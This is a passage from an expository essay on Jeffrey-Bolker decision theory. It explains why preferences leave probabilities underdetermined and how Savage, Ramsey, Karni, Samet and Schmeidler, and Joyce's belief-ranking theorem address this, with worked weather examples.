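With the original numbers, the disjunction "good or neutral weather" has desirability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. With c at 0.5, the new probabilities and desirabilities give (0.45 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0)/0.75 = 0.4. Applying the formula for D′ to the old desirability gives the same result, 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The desirability of "neutral or bad weather" falls from about −0.43 to about −0.55. On both scales the order from best to worst is good, good or neutral, neutral, neutral or bad, bad.

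However, the order of the probabilities has changed. Bad weather was more likely than good (0.4 against 0.3) and is now less likely (0.25 against 0.45). The two are equally likely when c is 1/6, and good weather is more likely for any larger c.

A smaller change in c would leave bad weather ahead of good but would still reverse other comparisons. If c is 0.1, for example, a part of bad weather with probability 0.32 drops to 0.296, while good weather rises from 0.3 to 0.33. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that such reversals are unavoidable. By a theorem that Villegas published in 1964, two different probability functions of the kind Bolker's theorem yields never order all propositions alike. This is because, for any number n, we can divide T into n parts that are equally probable according to the first function. If the second function orders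 propositions in the same way, the parts are equally probable according to it too. Comparing a proposition with different numbers of these parts then confines its probability to the same narrow interval on both functions, and the interval shrinks to a point as n grows.

The mathematics doesn't single out the row for c = 0 as the agent's real attitudes. If we had started from the row for c = 0.5, the same formulas with c = −0.5 would have given us the original numbers. Someone who knew only the agent's preferences could not tell whether she considers bad weather quite likely and mildly unpleasant or unlikely and dreadful.

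Savage could use gambles to find out which kind of weather a person thinks more likely. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explain this difference from their own theory by saying that other theories start from a richer set of preferences, which includes preferences over such gambles.

Adding propositions about prizes to the algebra would not be enough to fix the agent's probabilities. Suppose that a prize adds 0.25 to the desirability of either kind of weather, and that she thinks a prize so unlikely that her other numbers hardly change. With c at 0.5, the desirability of good weather with the prize goes from 1.25 to about 0.77, and that of bad weather with the prize goes from −0.5 to about −0.67. On the new scale, the prize is therefore worth about 0.10 in good weather and 0.53 in bad. If she would rather have the prize tied to bad weather, that may be because she thinks bad weather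 more likely, or because the prize would be worth more to her then. Savage excludes the second explanation by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

### The permitted range

The number c must keep 1 + cD positive for everything the agent ranks. This means c must be greater than −1 for good weather and less than 4/3 for bad weather. Everything else she ranks has a desirability between those of good and bad weather, so there are no further restrictions.

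The new probability of good weather is 0.3(1 + c), and that of bad weather is 0.4 − 0.3c. As c increases, the first rises from 0 to 0.7 and the second falls from 0.7 to 0. The endpoints are excluded because one kind of weather would then have probability zero.

In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2022) proved a general result of this kind for agents who care about a finite number of outcomes. They use Savage's states of the world but let each state include its outcome, and their agents rank events by desirability, as Jeffrey's do. Preferences fix all probabilities conditional on each outcome. The probabilities of the outcomes themselves can lie anywhere on an open interval, and some outcome has probability zero at each end.

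Samet and Schmeidler order the interval by optimism. One probability function is more optimistic than another if, for any two outcomes, it gives higher odds on the better one. A more optimistic probability always goes with a "more content" utility, their term for one on which moving further up the ranking brings relatively smaller gains. With three outcomes, they show that one product stays constant: the odds of the best outcome against the worst, times the ratio of the gain from middle to best to the gain from worst to middle. In the weather example this is (0.3/0.4) × (1/0.75) = 1 on the original numbers and (0.45/0.25) × (0.67/1.2) = 1 on the new ones. The product equals 1 because the agent is indifferent between neutral weather and "good or bad weather", so the gain and loss relative to neutral balance when weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences fix this balance but not how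 much of it comes from the odds and how much from the gains.

Since D is v/P, we can also write P′ as P + cv. The probabilities therefore move along a straight line as c varies, and an even mixture of any two probability functions that fit the preferences also fits them. Samet and Schmeidler mention in a 2019 draft of their paper that Gödel suggested this linear structure to Jeffrey.

### What the preferences do settle

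If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same number, 1 + cD, so every permitted change of P preserves the ratio between them. For example, suppose good weather is equally desirable whether or not it is windy. If half of good weather is windy on the original probabilities, half of it is windy on all the others. The Impartiality axiom guarantees this comparison.

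If a proposition is exactly as desirable as T, the transformation multiplies its probability by 1 and so leaves it unchanged. In every row of the table, neutral weather has probability 0.3 and "good or bad weather" has probability 0.7. The same is true of a coin toss that is unrelated to the weather and that the agent does not care about. If heads has probability 0.5 on one probability function that fits the agent's preferences, it has probability 0.5 on all of them.

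The preferences also settle some comparisons of probability between propositions that differ in desirability. Joyce uses the term "manifest confidence ranking" for the comparisons that hold under every probability function that fits the agent's preferences. In the example, "the coin lands tails and the weather is good" has a probability between 0 and 0.35, so it is always less likely than heads. Probabilities change linearly across the range of fitting functions, so we can test any comparison at the two ends. If one proposition is more probable than another at both ends, it is more probable everywhere in between. In the example, good, neutral and bad weather have probabilities close to 0, 0.3 and 0.7 near one end, and close to 0.7, 0.3 and 0 near the other.

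The preferences do not determine whether good weather is more probable than bad, or than neutral. Probability comparisons between propositions at opposite ends of the preference ranking are generally the easiest to reverse, because changing c raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other.

### Unbounded preferences

If T has desirability 0, the best proposition the agent ranks has desirability s, and the worst has desirability −m, then c must lie between −1/s and 1/m. More extreme desirabilities narrow this range, which makes the agent's probabilities more definite.

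Even very unlikely outcomes can greatly narrow the range of probabilities that fit an agent's preferences. Suppose the weather agent also recognises a one-in-a-million chance of a lottery win worth 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of an accident worth −100. We subtract both chances from the probability of neutral weather, so the probabilities of good and bad weather stay the same. Now c has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, since otherwise the win or the accident would have a probability of zero or less. The probability of good weather, which could previously be anything between 0 and 0.7, must now lie between 0.297 and 0.303.

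If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0. For any positive c, however small, some proposition has a desirability below −1/c, which makes 1 + cD negative. For any negative c, a sufficiently good proposition does the same. The probabilities are therefore unique, and only the zero and unit of the desirability scale remain arbitrary. Bolker distinguishes the two cases by whether the positive measures in the space V from the existence proof form a one-dimensional or a two-dimensional family. When preferences are unbounded, the family is one-dimensional, because all of these measures are multiples of P.

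P is again not unique if desirabilities have a limit on just one side. Suppose they rise without limit but never fall below −0.75. Then c cannot be negative, but it can still be anything from 0 up to 4/3. If c is 0.5, the new desirability is D/(1 + 0.5D), which is always less than 2, so the new scale has an upper limit even though the old one had none.

We can also turn a bounded desirability scale into an unbounded one, provided no proposition reaches the upper bound. Suppose an agent recognises better and better kinds of day, the nth of which has desirability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and everything she ranks has desirability below 1. If c is −1, the desirability of the nth kind becomes 2ⁿ − 1, which grows without limit, while its probability is divided by 2ⁿ. Her preferences are the same on both scales. Broome concludes that a lack of bounds need not mean that anything is extremely desirable, "whatever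 that might mean". This transformation is unavailable in the original weather example because good weather itself has the highest desirability.

### The St. Petersburg game

Most versions of expected utility theory do not allow unbounded utilities, because of the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the player $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and has no finite sum. If money has diminishing utility but utility has no upper limit, we can always choose larger prizes whose utilities double with each toss.

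A game with infinite expected utility would make an agent's choices absurd. As Hájek explains, she would be indifferent between the game and a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it, and between the game and a version that pays a dollar more whatever happens.

In Savage's theory, the game follows from unbounded utility because an agent has preferences over every way of attaching prizes to states. It does not follow in Jeffrey's theory, where propositions keep the probabilities the agent gives them and very desirable ones may be very improbable. Suppose that for each positive integer n there is a good proposition of desirability 2ⁿ and a bad one of desirability −2ⁿ, each with probability 1.5/4ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying desirability by probability gives 1.5/2ⁿ for each good proposition, and these products add up to 1.5. Those for the bad propositions add up to −1.5. Desirability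 is unbounded in both directions, but no proposition has infinite desirability, and even the disjunction of all the good propositions has a desirability of only 1.5/0.5 = 3.

The argument therefore fails to show that unbounded preferences are inconsistent in Jeffrey's framework. It does show that an agent with such preferences must give probability zero to a genuine St. Petersburg game whose prizes double in desirability. If she gave the game any positive probability, its value would be infinite, which the axioms exclude.

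Jeffrey thought this reasonable. He argued that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank could cover the prizes, and if a government printed the money, inflation would make the larger prizes worth much less. Hájek objects that the theory is about the agent's opinions, not the facts about banks. She may give the offer only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine, but a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. To avoid this, she must be completely certain that there are no such games. That is an odd demand for rationality to make, especially for Jeffrey, who did not want knowledge to rest on certainties. Hájek thinks Jeffrey really had in mind a joint limit that the axioms impose on probabilities and desirabilities: the agent can give a game positive probability only if its prizes do not grow in the St. Petersburg way for her.

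Joyce goes further and regards a version of the game with prizes measured in utility as a compelling reason never to have unbounded preferences, so he expects non-uniqueness to be the normal case. But Hájek notes that if all desirabilities must be bounded, no agent could have precise probabilities according to the representation, even in principle. He does not think rationality could require this either.

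The game alone does not establish Joyce's conclusion. An agent with unbounded preferences must be certain that nobody is offering such a game, but agents with bounded preferences must also give probability zero to some things that seem possible. In an atomless algebra, every proposition can be divided without end, so a single possible world lies inside propositions of ever smaller probability and cannot itself have positive probability.

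### What unbounded preferences are like

Only unbounded preferences fix P, and Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey says what is special about them. If preferences are unbounded, then for every proposition the agent ranks there is a better one and a worse one. But bounded preferences can have this feature too. If desirabilities come as close as we like to 1 and −1 without reaching either, there is no best or worst proposition, but c can still be anything from −1 to 1. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition for unboundedness, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque".

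Suppose a good proposition and a bad one offset each other, so that the agent is indifferent between their disjunction and T. Her preferences fix the probability of the disjunction. They also fix how much bad weather it would take to offset the good proposition, which measures how much is at stake. In the original example, good weather offsets all of the bad weather, and their disjunction has probability 0.7. The lottery win offsets only about one three-thousandth of the bad weather, but the disjunction of the win and the accident has a probability of two in a million. The ratio of stake to probability is therefore more than a hundred times as large for the second pair. Preferences are unbounded exactly when this ratio can be as large as we like. An agent with unbounded preferences would therefore need infinitely many pairs whose ratios grow without limit, and no finite number of her preferences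 could show that she has them.

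## The view that preferences should settle beliefs

Many decision theorists consider it a defect of Jeffrey's theory that preferences rarely fix an agent's probabilities. We attribute beliefs and desires to people to explain what they do, and on this view behaviour can show only what a person prefers. If two accounts of a person's beliefs fit exactly the same preferences, nothing that person does could favour one over the other. These critics argue that if we cannot tell from all the preferences of the weather agent in the last section whether she thinks good weather likelier than bad, the theory no longer describes beliefs and desires.

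The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with economists, who have traditionally distrusted talk of beliefs and desires that goes beyond what preferences can establish. It suggests that this distrust may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey. Their standard is Savage's theory. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) reports that theory's reputation as "the crowning glory of decision theory". *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) describes deriving probability from preference alone as the main tradition of decision theory, and objects that Bolker's theorem does not separate an agent's beliefs from her desires.

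Mongin and Baccelli point out that a bet's expected utility, calculated with Jeffrey's probabilities and desirabilities, depends on which of the pairs that fit the agent's preferences we use. Take again the prize that adds 0.25 to the desirability of either good or bad weather, and suppose the weather agent can choose which to bet on. With the original numbers, a prize in good weather adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to her expected utility and a prize in bad weather adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so she should bet on bad weather. If we set c to −0.5, good weather has probability 0.15 and the prize adds 1.33 to its desirability, while bad weather has probability 0.55 and the prize adds about 0.15. The bet on good weather then adds 0.2 and the bet on bad weather about 0.08, so she should bet on good weather. We therefore cannot work out which bet she would take from her preferences about weather and prizes.

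Savage, and before him the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, found unique probabilities by including preferences between bets in the evidence.

### Savage's bets

Savage defines "more likely" by which event an agent would rather stake a prize on. An agent who prefers getting $100 if it rains tomorrow to getting $100 if it snows, with nothing otherwise in either case, thinks rain more likely than snow.

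Besides requiring that the answer be the same whatever the prize, he requires that outcomes have the same ranking in every state, so that $100 is better than nothing whether it rains or snows. Under a further axiom, the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts does not depend on what happens in states where they have the same outcome. Neither of the bets above pays anything if the sun shines. If both paid $100 then too, the principle implies that she would still prefer the first. She therefore considers "rain or sun" more likely than "snow or sun", as a ranking by probability requires.

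We can get numbers from this ranking by comparing rain with tickets in a raffle. Suppose she thinks each of 100 tickets is equally likely to win. If she would rather stake the prize on rain than on 29 tickets, but would rather stake it on 31 tickets than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31. Another of Savage's axioms guarantees that we can always divide the states more finely, and so narrow the interval to a single number.

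One can accept preferences between bets as a way of measuring belief without accepting them as a definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. She has no preferences between bets, so by Savage's definition she does not think anything more likely than anything else. Savage's axioms exclude such people, but if one existed, she could surely think rain more likely than snow.

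### Ramsey's neutral propositions

Ramsey set out his method in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He thought that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we say how to measure it, and that the strength of a feeling is no guide, because nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted. He considered betting for money a basically sound but inexact measure, because an extra pound may be worth less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy or dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion.

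Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the method. It begins with a proposition N that is "ethically neutral", meaning that for any other proposition Q, the agent finds Q equally good whether or not N is true as well. A dust storm on Mars might be an example. Suppose that she prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between these two prospects:

- sun if N is true, and snow if it is not;
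- snow if N is true, and sun if it is not.

If p is her probability for N, and the prospects are worth their expected desirabilities, then

pD(sun) + (1 − p)D(snow) = pD(snow) + (1 − p)D(sun).

Since D(sun) and D(snow) differ, p must be 1/2.

Using N, we can construct a scale of desirability. We give sun the number 1 and snow the number 0. If she finds a cloudy day exactly as good as "sun if N, snow if not", it gets 0.5. Whatever is as good as "cloud if N, snow if not" gets 0.25, and so on. To extend the scale upwards, we look for something so good that sun is halfway between it and snow, and give it the number 2.

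We can then measure her belief in any proposition R, including one she cares about. Let X be an outcome in which R is true and Y one in which it is false, and suppose she is indifferent between Z and the prospect of X if R is true and Y if it is not. Then

P(R) = [D(Z) − D(Y)] / [D(X) − D(Y)].

For example, let R be rain, X reading by the fire while it rains, and Y a dry day at home. Suppose an agent values X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. If the prospect of X if it rains and Y if it does not is as good to her as something worth 0.38, her probability for R is (0.38 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

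Ramsey's method allows the value of reading by the fire to depend on the weather. Bradley considers this a great advantage over Savage, since hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening but sickly on a summer's day. Only the neutral propositions must make no difference to the value of anything else, and he thinks some propositions come close enough. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, gives a theorem that does without them.

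The method also needs a wide range of outcomes. To prove that the measured beliefs obey the laws of probability, Bradley assumes that for any propositions P and Q there is some R such that "P and R" is exactly as good as Q. He defends this assumption by arguing that nothing is good or bad in itself. However bad rain is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it would be welcome.

### Bets that nobody could offer

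Savage's agent must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes. Broome named this the rectangular field assumption, after the table of acts against states, in which every cell can contain any outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why this conflicts with another of Savage's requirements. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend, and the weather may be hot or cold. If the outcomes are just "lemonade" and "cocoa", their values depend on the weather. She may prefer lemonade in the heat and cocoa in the cold to the reverse, but we can't infer from this which weather she expects. We therefore have to include the weather in the outcomes, which makes four: lemonade on a hot day, lemonade on a cold day, cocoa on a hot day and cocoa on a cold day. There are 4 × 4 = 16 functions from the two states to these outcomes, but only four of them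 give a hot-day outcome in hot weather and a cold-day outcome in cold weather. Each of the other twelve includes a contradiction, such as drinking lemonade on a hot day when it is cold. The more fully we describe the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts she has to rank.

Ramsey's agent has to consider gambles like the earlier one, in which a coin toss decides the weather, though she does not have to consider having lemonade on a hot day when the day is cold. Jeffrey objected that such gambles require her to imagine a world with different causes from those she believes in. Bradley explains that Jeffrey thought this would spoil the measurement because, to make her take the offer seriously, we would have to persuade her that we can control the weather with a coin, which would change the beliefs we wanted to measure. Ramsey had found the same fault with bets for money.

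In Ramsey's defence, Bradley replies that the agent need not believe the offer. She only has to tell us which prospect she would prefer if it were reliable. We can construct a ranking from her answers to such questions and use it to calculate her degrees of belief. She does not have to look inward and report a number, which Ramsey thought people could not do. Bradley remarks that a method based purely on observed choices would suit earthworms as well as philosophers, but this one requires her to reflect on her preferences and put them into words.

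I think this answers Jeffrey's worry about altering the agent's beliefs, but it gives up the premise that made non-uniqueness look so serious. If we can ask someone whether she would prefer sun on heads or sun on tails in a world where coins controlled the weather, it is hard to see why we can't ask her whether she thinks sun is more likely than snow. Bradley notes that Ramsey seems to have distrusted answers to the second kind of question too, although the two kinds look much alike.

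### Different beliefs behind the same bets

Even if we grant Savage all his acts, his preferences fix the probabilities only with the help of a further assumption. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose that an agent can bet on rain or on dry weather, and that losing a bet is worth 0 to her. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Rain | Dry |
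|---|---|---|
| Probability, first description | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Utility of the prize, first description | 6 | 6 |
| Probability, second description | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Utility of the prize, second description | 4 | 9 |

To get the second description, we multiply the probability of rain by 1.5 and divide the utility of anything she receives in rain by 1.5. We do the same for dry weather, using 2/3. The products of probability and utility stay the same, so the bet on rain is still worth 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the bet on dry weather is still worth 0.6 × 6 = 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. She prefers the bet on dry weather, either because she thinks dry weather is more likely or because the prize would be worth much more to her then.

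The same method works for any number of states and any positive factors γ(s). If the new probabilities do not sum to 1, we divide them all by their total. This divides the expected utility of every act by the same number, so the ranking of acts does not change.

Savage's axioms allow the second description, because they require outcomes to have the same *ranking* in every state, and dividing utilities by a positive number does not change the ranking. But the description violates the convention that an outcome has the same *utility* in every state. By Savage's theorem, only one probability function fits the preferences if we adopt this convention. Karni argues that no choice between acts could test the convention, so the uniqueness does not come from the agent's choices. He raises the same objection to the other theories that use Savage's framework, including Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's,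 in which the outcomes are lotteries with known chances.

Without the convention, preferences restrict probabilities less in Savage's theory than in Jeffrey's. In the example, we could give rain any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing suitable factors, and with more states we could choose a separate factor for each. In Jeffrey's theory, all the changes depend on the single number c, because the agent also ranks "rain and the prize" against "dry weather and the prize". She is indifferent between them on the first description and prefers the prize in dry weather on the second.

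Ramsey's agent makes such comparisons too, so the calculation does not undermine his method. But nobody can choose whether it rains, so nobody could observe these preferences in the agent's choices. The critics' argument therefore works against Savage as well. If choices between acts are the only evidence, we cannot use his theory to determine which of two events a person thinks is more likely.

Karni cites work on insurance in which it matters which description is right, even though they predict the same bets. An insurer might attribute the wrong probabilities and utilities to a customer, although they fit all her choices so far. If new information then requires a change to the policy, the insurer may offer one that she is willing to buy but that gives her the wrong incentives.

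Karni's own theory uses further choices to reveal the difference. Its agents can influence what happens to them, for example by dieting to avoid heart disease, and can bet on the result. They can also make both decisions depend on information such as a blood test. Some bets pay just enough to make up for the harm that an illness does to the agent. While she holds such a bet, she does not mind whether she falls ill, so the test result should not affect how strongly she prefers one diet to another. An observer can use this to identify these bets from her choices, and Karni derives unique probabilities from them without assuming that money is worth the same in sickness and in health. He does assume that, in a given state of health, her diet and the test result do not affect how much more she values one payment than another. The theory meets the demand for beliefs based on choice, but it requires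 agents to rank a very large set of plans.

### Ranking events under different acts

Samet and Schmeidler, whose agents rank events by desirability, also consider what happens when the agent's act varies. In one example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. Her choice of journal is the act, and it determines which of these outcomes occurs in each state of the world. She may hope that the editor will be Alice rather than Bob, if Alice is more likely to accept the paper.

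An observer can also tell from Eve's ranking of events which of them are outcomes, whereas in Savage's theory the observer has to guess. Acceptance is an outcome for Eve because she finds it just as good whatever detail we add, such as whether Alice is the editor. "Alice is the editor" is not an outcome, because adding that Alice wants a revision changes how good Eve finds it.

We saw in the last section that the ranking for a single act leaves a range of probabilities open. In a 2019 draft, Samet and Schmeidler prove that if the agent has a ranking for each of many acts, and the rankings are consistent in three ways, exactly one probability function fits them all. The same events must count as negligible under every act. If two acts have the same outcomes throughout two events, the agent must rank those events the same way under both acts. If two events are equally desirable under each of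 two acts, the test of which event is more likely must give the same result under both. The utility function is then also unique, except for its zero and unit.

Suppose an agent gives horses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of winning a race. If she holds a bet that pays when A or B wins, she finds those two results equally desirable, and her ranking of events fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 5 to 3. It does not fix the probability that C wins, so 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6 would fit just as well. But if she holds a bet that pays when B or C wins, her ranking fixes the ratio for these two at 3 to 2, and only the original probabilities have both ratios.

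In a 2018 draft, Samet and Schmeidler wrote that the lack of acts in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework made a unique pair of probability and utility impossible. This is true of agents who care about only finitely many outcomes, as the agents in their draft do, but unbounded preferences are an exception.

In their theorem, preferences determine whether an outcome is worth the same in every state. If Eve would rather have her paper accepted by Alice than by Bob, she violates one of the axioms. But the theorem still requires a ranking of every act that gives each outcome some chance of occurring, including most of Savage's impossible acts. It also relies on evidence other than choice, since Eve cannot choose who edits her paper. Samet and Schmeidler accept this and suggest that economists could learn what people desire from what they say about their lives online, or from brain recordings, which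 researchers have used to predict which products people will later choose.

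## The view that beliefs must be stated separately

Savage, Ramsey, Karni, and Samet and Schmeidler try to determine an agent's probabilities by finding out more about her preferences. Joyce thinks we should find out more about her beliefs instead. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), he holds that reasonable conditions on preference should not be expected to settle what someone believes, so it is right that Bolker's theorem leaves this open. The missing information is the agent's comparative belief ranking, her judgements about which propositions are more probable than others. Joyce adds axioms for this ranking to Bolker's axioms for preference. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* calls his theorem the best known of those that start from both preference and comparative belief, and credits Jeffrey with stating the idea earlier, in 1974.

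### Good preferences with incoherent beliefs

Joyce requires an agent to consider one proposition more probable than another if it is more probable on every probability function that fits her preferences. Where those functions differ, this requirement doesn't settle which proposition she must consider more probable. In the weather example, they differ on whether good weather is more probable than bad, and therefore on whether "not good" is more probable than "not bad". Suppose the agent thinks that good weather is more probable than bad, and also that "not good" is more probable than "not bad". No probability function allows both beliefs, because if good weather is more probable than bad, "not good" must be less probable than "not bad". Yet her preferences satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, and neither belief conflicts with them. Joyce proves that incoherent beliefs can accompany rational preferences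 in this way whenever the preferences are bounded.

One could exclude such an agent by requiring that people hold only the comparative beliefs that their preferences force on them. Joyce objects that a person's ability to hold beliefs would then depend on how strongly she desires things. A tiny chance of a big lottery win and of a terrible accident confines the weather agent's probability for good weather to between 0.297 and 0.303, so bad weather is more probable than good on every probability function that fits her preferences. Under the requirement, she could believe that bad weather is likelier if she cared this much about the lottery and the accident, but she would have to give up the belief if she came to care much less about them. Joyce's own example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire and can still consider some events unlikely.

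Another response is to replace Jeffrey's theory with one that gives unique probabilities. Joyce replies that such theories do this only by assuming an implausibly rich set of preferences. For any two events X and Y, they require a pair of prospects that match in two ways. The first must turn out exactly as well if X happens as the second does if Y happens, and the first must turn out exactly as well if X doesn't happen as the second does if Y doesn't. When X is wonderful and Y is dreadful, there will often be no such pair. He concludes that the laws of probability are a separate requirement on belief that we cannot reduce to conditions on preference.

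### When a belief ranking fits a probability function

Joyce takes his basic axioms for belief from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) gives a modern statement of them. The belief ranking must be complete and transitive, T must be more probable than F, and no proposition may be less probable than one that entails it. If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C". Jeffrey's agents can violate the analogous condition for preference, but this condition on belief excludes the incoherent weather agent. If good weather is more probable than bad, then "good or neutral" (not bad) must be more probable than "bad or neutral" (not good).

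These axioms do not guarantee a unique probability function. If someone distinguishes only two cases and thinks one more probable, any probability between 1/2 and 1 for that case fits her ranking. Other rankings satisfy the axioms but fit no probability function, as Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved in 1959.

For an example, take five runners, a to e, and give them weights of 3.9, 0.9, 2, 2.9 and 6. Someone ranks every set of possible winners by its total weight, with one exception. She thinks "a, b or d" is more probable than "c or e", although their weights are 7.7 and 8. No other set has a weight in between, so this exception does not disturb the rest of the ranking. She then makes these four judgements:

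- "a" is more probable than "b or d";
- "c or d" is more probable than "a or b";
- "b or e" is more probable than "a or d";
- "a, b or d" is more probable than "c or e".

Suppose some probability function fitted all four judgements. Adding up the more probable sides would count a, b and d twice and c and e once. Adding up the less probable sides would count each runner the same number of times as before, so the two totals would be equal. But each judgement requires its more probable side to be greater, so the first total would also have to be greater.

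Villegas (1964) proved in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras* that two further conditions guarantee exactly one probability function. The ranking must be atomless, which means that every proposition more probable than F has a part that is less probable than the whole but still more probable than F. It must also be continuous, which means that if none of "A₁", "A₁ or A₂", "A₁ or A₂ or A₃" and so on is more probable than B, then the disjunction of all the Aᵢ isn't either. Someone would violate continuity if she thought rain at least as probable as a coin landing heads within n tosses, for every n, but less probable than the coin ever landing heads.

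Under both conditions, we can measure any proposition against equally probable parts of T, as before, and continuity makes the resulting probability function countably additive. Mackenzie shows that Villegas's result can still hold when there are atoms, for example if an event that contains no atoms is at least as probable as its complement.

### The combined theorem

Joyce's theorem concerns an agent who ranks the same propositions both by preference and by probability. It has three groups of conditions:

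- her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms;
- her belief ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms and Villegas's continuity condition;
- the two rankings together satisfy a nullity condition and a version of Impartiality that mentions belief.

Then exactly one probability function P agrees with her belief ranking and, together with some D, obeys Jeffrey's formula and represents her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D is then unique up to a positive linear transformation, aD + b, where a is positive.

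The nullity condition identifies the propositions that have probability zero. A proposition X is no more probable than F exactly when there is some Y, incompatible with X and not equally desirable, such that "X or Y" is just as desirable as Y, which means X has no weight in the average. Bolker's strict version of Averaging does not allow this for any proposition the agent ranks, so she must consider all of them more probable than F. Joyce therefore does not have to list atomlessness as a separate condition on belief. In an atomless algebra, every ranked proposition splits into two others, and if both are more probable than F, each is less probable than the whole.

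Joyce's version of Impartiality connects the two rankings. Suppose Z is incompatible with both X and Y, Z is better than X, and X is at least as good as Y. If "Y or Z" is better than "X or Z", then combining X with Z lowers the average more than combining Y with Z does, even though X is no worse than Y. X must therefore be more probable than Y, and the axiom requires the agent to believe that it is. The axiom also requires this belief if Z is worse than X, and Y is at least as good as X, but "X or Z" is better than "Y or Z".

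In the weather example, let Z be good weather, X neutral weather, and Y bad weather on a day when two coins land heads. With the original numbers, Y has probability 0.1. The desirability of "Y or Z" is (0.3 − 0.075)/0.4 = 0.5625, while that of "X or Z" is 0.5. The agent must therefore consider neutral weather more probable than bad weather with two heads. Bolker's Impartiality requires different preference tests of probability to agree with one another, whereas Joyce's version requires them to agree with the agent's beliefs.

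In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Joyce (1999) proves a similar theorem for probabilities and preferences under a supposition.

### How one judgement fixes the probabilities

The weather agent's preferences leave the number c undetermined, so good weather has probability 0.3 + 0.3c and bad weather 0.4 − 0.3c. Suppose she judges the two equally probable. Then

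0.3 + 0.3c = 0.4 − 0.3c,

so c = 1/6. Good, neutral and bad weather have probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, and if we keep the unit we have used so far, their desirabilities are about 0.86, 0 and −0.86. Her preferences had already shown that good and bad weather offset each other. Since she also thinks them equally probable, they must be equally far from neutral.

To see why a single equality is enough, let P\* be the probability function that represents her beliefs, and let P and D be any pair that fits her preferences, with D(T) = 0. Joyce's version of Impartiality, together with continuity, makes the ratio of P\*(A) to P(A) the same for all equally desirable propositions. We can therefore write P\*(A) as P(A) × f(D(A)), where f is some function of desirability. Since P\* is additive, for any incompatible A and B,

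f(D(A or B)) = [P(A)f(D(A)) + P(B)f(D(B))] / [P(A) + P(B)].

But D(A or B) is the average of D(A) and D(B) with these same weights. So f always takes the average of two desirabilities to the corresponding average of its values, which means that its graph is a straight line. T has probability 1 on both functions and desirability 0, so f(0) = 1. This leaves only the slope of the line, which is c, and one equality between propositions of different desirability determines it. If X and Y are the propositions, then

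c = [P(Y) − P(X)] / [v(X) − v(Y)],

which in the example is 0.1/0.6.

Adding the judgment that two equally desirable propositions, such as windy and calm good weather, are equally probable would not help, because her preferences already determine whether they are. A strict comparison narrows the range of c without fixing it. For instance, if she thinks good weather is more probable than bad, c must be greater than 1/6.

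She may not find any two kinds of weather exactly equally probable, but she can compare them with the outcomes of a raffle. Suppose the raffle has 100 tickets and she does not care which one wins. Her preferences then fix the probability of each ticket at 0.01, just as they fix the probability of a coin toss she does not care about. If she thinks good weather more probable than a win for one of 34 given tickets, but less probable than a win for one of 36, then c lies between about 0.13 and 0.2. More tickets would narrow this range. Savage used a raffle in much the same way, but his agent had to stake a prize on each event, whereas Joyce's agent only has to say which event is more probable.

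Joyce calculates c in the opposite direction. He starts with the full belief ranking, uses Villegas's theorem to obtain P\*, and then takes any proposition A with a positive value and sets

c = [P\*(A) − P(A)] / v(A).

Good weather gives (0.35 − 0.3)/0.3 = 1/6. Bad weather has a negative value, but it gives the same answer, (0.35 − 0.4)/(−0.3) = 1/6.

A single equality gives the right value of c only if some permitted value fits all the agent's beliefs, and we need the whole ranking that Joyce asks for to establish that. Suppose the agent thinks good and bad weather equally probable, but neutral weather more probable than either. These beliefs are consistent, since the probabilities could be 0.4 for neutral weather and 0.3 each for good and bad. However, her preferences fix neutral weather at 0.3, which leaves 0.35 each for good and bad. No value of c fits both judgements, and we would have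 missed the conflict if we had asked only about good and bad weather.

Few people have an opinion about every pair of propositions. Joyce therefore reads the axioms, in Jeffrey's spirit, as requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in her ranking without violating them. An agent whose only relevant opinion is that good weather is more probable than bad can be perfectly rational, even though c could be anything from 1/6 to 4/3 and her probabilities are therefore not unique.

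### Observing the belief ranking

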